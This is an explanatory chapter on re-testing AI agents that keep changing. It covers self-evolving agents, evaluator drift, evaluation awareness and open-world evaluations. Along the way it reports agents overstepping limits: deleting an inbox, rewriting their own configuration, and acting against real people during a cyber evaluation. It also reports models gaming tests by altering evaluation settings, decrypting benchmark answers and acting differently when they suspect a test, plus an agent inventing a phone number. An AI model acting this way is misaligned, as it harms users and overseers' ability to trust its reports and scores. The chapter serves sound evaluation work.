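When searching for faults in a car's software, it makes sense to exclude crashes that no car could have prevented. Ghazal and colleagues call a collision avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. By this rule, 39.8 per cent of collisions were avoidable when the tested car drove at up to 60 miles per hour, and 80.3 per cent when its target speed was 20 per cent lower. The rule is rough, since a better driver might still have crashed despite the spare room. A company estimating total harm should still count the crashes classed as unavoidable, because driving more slowly might prevent some of them.

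Adaptive stress testing weights failures by their likelihood, which is sensible for wind, sensor noise and ordinary pilots. But a situation's natural frequency matters little if somebody could create it on purpose. Weighting by likelihood would be a mistake for a web assistant that strangers have a motive to manipulate, since an attacker can make a one-in-a-billion page appear every time.

An artificial situation can also reveal a fault that matters in ordinary ones. Many of the football levels put players in positions that might never occur in a real match, but a policy that passes to offside players could do so in any match. To check, a tester can move the players step by step towards positions recorded in normal play and see whether the mistake persists.

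## Re-testing systems that keep changing

The results of random samples, goal tests and failure searches all apply to the version of the agent that the tester ran. If the agent keeps learning after the test, people will soon be using a different agent, and someone has to decide how long the old result still counts.

### What makes a result expire

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers on agents that update themselves from experience and on related systems. They divide such an agent at step t into four parts:

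agentₜ = (weightsₜ, memoryₜ, toolsₜ, workflowₜ).

The weights are the model's learned parameters, and the workflow is the set of rules for ordering and dividing its work. Changing any one of the four parts can change the agent's behaviour.

Changes to memory are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a user in a hurry tells a shopping assistant to buy printer paper without asking for confirmation. The assistant stores a note that this user does not want to confirm purchases. A month later, with no change to the model, it relies on that note to buy a $900 flight without asking. Chen and colleagues point out that the same content may be harmless as passing context, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once it becomes a workflow rule. They also cite evidence that experience from harmless tasks can make agents less safe.

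A test of an agent with an empty memory is therefore weak evidence about the same agent after six months of use. The tester should also load memories from real or realistic use, and record the exact version of all four parts with the result. New tools need similar care, because an agent that could previously only give a wrong answer can make a wrong purchase once it has a payment tool. The websites an agent visits can also change while the agent stays the same.

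A test result can stop being valid even during a single task. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenClaw, a software agent, was working on a user's email with an instruction to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the process that condenses earlier text dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

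### Does unpredictable mean unbounded?

Researchers disagree about how well anyone can control a system designed to keep producing new things. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control. Developers usually train a system by rewarding something close to the result they want, but in open-ended search they often reward something much less direct, such as survival or novelty, and hope that useful things will emerge. Natural selection, for example, favored only survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control.

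Ecoffet and colleagues accept that predicting what such a search will produce from its starting conditions may be intractable, but they leave open the possibility that it has higher-level regularities that researchers could learn to predict. A developer can look for these by running the same process many times. If a hazard appears in none of 20 independent runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on its frequency is about 14 per cent of runs, which is loose but tells the developer more than a single run could.

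Sheth and colleagues, revising a paper from 2025, call open-ended systems intrinsically unpredictable and want researchers to address the risks before large-scale deployment. Their argument starts from the novelty condition, under which an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later. They then define the estimated risk of a future artefact X as

Rₜ(X) = E[h(X) | Mₜ],

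where h is the harm it does and Mₜ is the state of the observer's predictive model at time t. A safety certificate fails if an artefact at time t′ has an estimated risk of at most ε, the acceptable threshold, but a later one at time t* has an estimated risk above ε.

Hughes and colleagues use the same idea of novelty but see more room for control. They argue that people must guide open-ended systems towards knowledge that humans can understand and benefit from. In the systems they describe, a model varies existing artefacts and then selects which ones to explore further, so developers can build safety methods into either step. But they acknowledge that an AI system with a better memory than ours may still find its outputs learnable when people can no longer follow them, so they give human observers priority on questions of safety.

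Risks can be bounded even when outputs are unpredictable. If a bank limits a shopping assistant to $50 a day, the assistant can't spend more than $1,500 in 30 days, even though nobody can predict what it will buy. Sheth and colleagues themselves say that their condition for losing alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

The formula for a failed certificate also describes a fairly manageable case. It uses the observer's knowledge at time t for both artefacts, so the observer can already tell that the later one is too risky, and the certificate should have ended before t*. The formula does not cover the much worse case where the observer wrongly estimates that the risk is low.

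The learnability condition also helps the tester. In the earlier example of solved puzzles, each puzzle adds one new technique, so an observer who stopped looking 30 puzzles ago faces a loss of 30 bits, while one who catches up after every five puzzles never faces a loss of more than five bits. Frequent re-testing can therefore limit how much unfamiliar behaviour builds up between tests, as long as the tester can keep pace with the system.

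These replies have weaknesses. A spending limit does not stop an agent from sending a cruel email, and a dangerous pathogen designed by a system may do harm as soon as someone can read the design. Limits also fail if the agent can change them. The case for safety work before deployment is therefore strong for systems whose outputs could do severe harm immediately. The two OpenClaw cases also support it, but they are poor evidence that the risks were impossible to bound, because a confirmation rule enforced outside the agent's memory would probably have saved the inbox, and write protection would have kept the configuration file unchanged.

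### Re-testing with three sets of levels

A re-test should show whether the agent has kept its old abilities, whether it copes with new situations and whether old faults have come back. A practical way is to test the first with a frozen held-out suite, the second with freshly generated levels and the third with an archive of past failures.

The tester first saves a copy of the agent, including its memory and tools, and restores that copy after every level. Otherwise the agent may learn from the levels and change during the test. Both the new version and the last approved version then attempt all three sets.

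Rerunning the old version takes extra time, but without it a lower score on fresh levels could mean either that the agent is worse or that the levels are harder. It also helps to draw some fresh levels from the original generator, with new random seeds, and some from the current one, because the current generator may have drifted towards a few kinds of level.

Some levels are in the archive partly because the agent was unlucky. An agent that fails a level 30 per cent of the time will pass it on 70 per cent of later attempts without any change, so a pass could be mistaken for a repair. To confirm a repair, the tester needs to run both the old and new versions repeatedly. If the old version passes as often as the new one, nothing has improved. If the failure rate were still 30 per cent, ten passes in a row would happen less than 3 per cent of the time.

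Running both versions on the same levels lets the tester count how many the update fixed and how many it broke. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Set | Levels | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen suite | 1,000 | 55 | 15 | +4.0 points |
| Fresh levels | 1,000 | 40 | 50 | −1.0 point |

The standard error of each net change is roughly the square root of the number of levels whose result changed, divided by the total number of levels. That gives 0.8 points for the frozen suite and 0.9 for the fresh levels. The gain on the frozen suite is almost five standard errors, so it is not luck, but there is no sign of it on the fresh levels. The agent, or the people training it, have probably adapted to the suite.

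Other patterns have other likely causes. In this table, each entry compares the new version with the old one.

| Frozen suite | Fresh levels | Past failures | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | The agent has improved | Whether it recognised the tests |
| Better | Same | Better | It has adapted to the stored levels | Altered copies of those levels |
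| Same | Same | Better | The repair is narrow | Variations on the repaired failures |
| Same | Worse | Same | It has a weakness that older levels miss | What the failed levels have in common |
| Worse | Better | Same | It has lost old skills while gaining new ones | Whether users still need the old skills |
| Better | Better | Worse | An old fault has returned | Which update brought it back |

If nothing changes on any set, the agent may be stable or the levels may be too easy to show a difference. Agreement between the sets is weaker evidence if the same program grades all three, because a fault in the grader would affect every result. A net gain should not decide a safety question. If one of the 15 broken levels in the example involves sending a user's medical records to a stranger, the 55 fixed levels don't make up for it.

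An agent that passes an archived level it once failed may still retain the cause of the failure. Suppose the shopping assistant's developer deletes the note about confirming purchases. The assistant may already have copied the note into a summary or turned it into a workflow rule, and the behaviour could return once learning resumes. Chen and colleagues found little evidence in the literature on whether repairs last in these circumstances. The tester should therefore repair the fault, run the archived level, let a copy of the agent learn for a while, and then run the level again on that copy.

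Frequent re-testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. As in the earlier calculation, an agent that fails on 0.1 per cent of levels has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 3,000 random ones. If a developer tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes rises to 64 per cent. Requiring each version to pass about 6,000 tests without a failure would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent. This matters most for a system that proposes many updates to itself and keeps whichever ones pass.

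### Should the evaluator change as well?

When a system writes its own tasks and grades its own work, the training score may keep rising while the agent gets no better. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that policies, generators and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance on independent criteria stagnates or declines. They recommend separately measuring the agent's ability, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of its tasks. A fixed safety suite from outside the training process gives developers one measure that stays the same as the system changes.

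A changing evaluator can easily hide a decline. Suppose a safety judge passes 95 per cent of an agent's answers in January, and an updated judge passes 95 per cent of the updated agent's answers in June. Running each judge on both sets of answers might show this:

| Answers from | January judge | June judge |
|---|---|---|
| January agent | 95% | 98% |
| June agent | 92% | 95% |

Both judges rate the June agent three points lower. The official results show no change because the June judge is three points more lenient.

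The main argument for evaluators that evolve comes from research on discovery. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, describe a "verifier gap", the difficulty of judging a new concept whose value appears only after people have used it. Sometimes the standard of success is clear but slow to apply, as with a drug that needs years of clinical trials. In other cases, the existing standard can't measure the concept's value because the problems that would demonstrate it can't yet be stated. They conclude that open-ended AI needs evaluation methods that can extend themselves.

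This argument is stronger for usefulness than for safety, because a safety evaluator can often notice that an agent deleted somebody's files without appreciating a new idea. But fixed safety suites still have gaps. For example, a suite written before an agent could make phone calls won't test what it says on the phone.

Fixed test suites also become less useful over time. Answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, have leaked into papers and blog posts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Scores can also bunch together near the top. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had lost much of their ability to distinguish between the best models. The share was 54.5 per cent for benchmarks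 over five years old and 42.9 per cent for those under two, so replacing old tests with new ones helps only somewhat.

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend using both changing tests, to resist leaks, and fixed versions, to allow comparison over time. This seems right if people outside the training process control the changes. Before replacing an evaluator, the tester can run the old and new ones on the same answers, as in the table above, and check the new one against cases whose correct verdict is known. A few levels should stay sealed for major releases, because a suite becomes a little less independent each time a developer uses it to choose an update.

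An agent should not be able to influence how it is scored. AI agents have already altered the settings of evaluations they were taking. Removing write access to the evaluation blocks the most direct route, but an agent can still affect its future scores if the evaluator learns from examples the agent produced, or if the agent decides which of its failures enter the archive.

### Agents that react to being tested

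A re-test is useful only if the agent behaves roughly as it would in use. Language models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a developer whose models don't recognise tests today may later release models that do. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to near the level of American models within a few months.

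A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 counted only transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, and the figure was 43 per cent, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how those choices changed. The score would be the same whether awareness of a test made a model more careful or more reckless.

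In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice measured the effect directly in a small experiment on another Anthropic model. The experiment gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, either unchanged or with an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The table shows how often they took the shortcut.

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
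|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model looks 23 points better without the line and 46 points better with it, so one sentence doubles the apparent progress. Fable 5.2 may cheat more than 34 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. For example, if it already suspected a test in 40 per cent of the runs without the line, and cheated in 7 per cent of those, it must have cheated in 52 per cent of the others to produce an overall rate of 34 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

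Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction on long tasks at OpenAI in which agents meet a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable decisions during real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

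The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned a benchmark that measured behaviour, which reveals much of the objective. An agent that sees a warning might continue if it thinks the test is about perseverance, or stop if it thinks the test is about safety. But the studies used different models and tasks, so Fable 5.2 may instead react more strongly to any mention of a test.

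A safety score can be too high or too low, and the error may change from one version to the next. Testers can estimate this error by running the same levels with and without signs of a test, varying the stated objective, and comparing the results with similar decisions from real use. The comparison with real use is the most relevant, but it requires finding equally difficult real decisions.

Reading the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion is a less dependable check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let overseers catch misbehaving agents are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.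 If a new version mentions tests less often, it may suspect them less, or its written reasoning may have become a poorer guide to what it is doing.

### Open-world evaluations

Another way to make tests more realistic is to give an agent a real job. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for a small number of long, messy tasks, usually in real settings. People study the agent's logs in detail and may step in when something irrelevant to the test blocks it. In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store, which involved signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review.

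The agent succeeded but needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where certain credentials were stored. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on developing the app, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for the review process. A grader that checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a complete success.

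A real app store gives an agent fewer clues that it is being tested than an artificial environment does, and it contains obstacles that no designer thought to include. But one success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, because the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the success rate is only 5 per cent. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise the bound to 74 per cent, but would require ten submissions to Apple's reviewers.

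Kapoor and colleagues accept that these evaluations can't rank agents cleanly, because results may vary more between runs than between agents. They intend the evaluations to show what an agent can do under favourable conditions, so the results are well suited to giving early warning of a dangerous ability but much less suited to estimating how often an agent will misbehave.

Open-world evaluations are also hard to repeat after an update. Websites change, and reports of earlier attempts appear online where a later agent can find them. If next year's agent publishes its app without help, it may be more capable, or it may have read how the first one did it. Running the old version alongside the new one would help, but both would have access to the new information, and the old one may no longer work with current tools.

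Realistic tests also expose other people to the agent's mistakes. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation that gave agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents used this access to act against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its testing.

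The faults that people find in the logs of an open-world evaluation may be its most useful product for re-testing. A tester could turn the invented phone number into an archived level where a form requires a number, the agent's files don't contain one, and the agent can ask the user for it. Unlike the original trial, that level could run hundreds of times on every later version of the agent without involving Apple.
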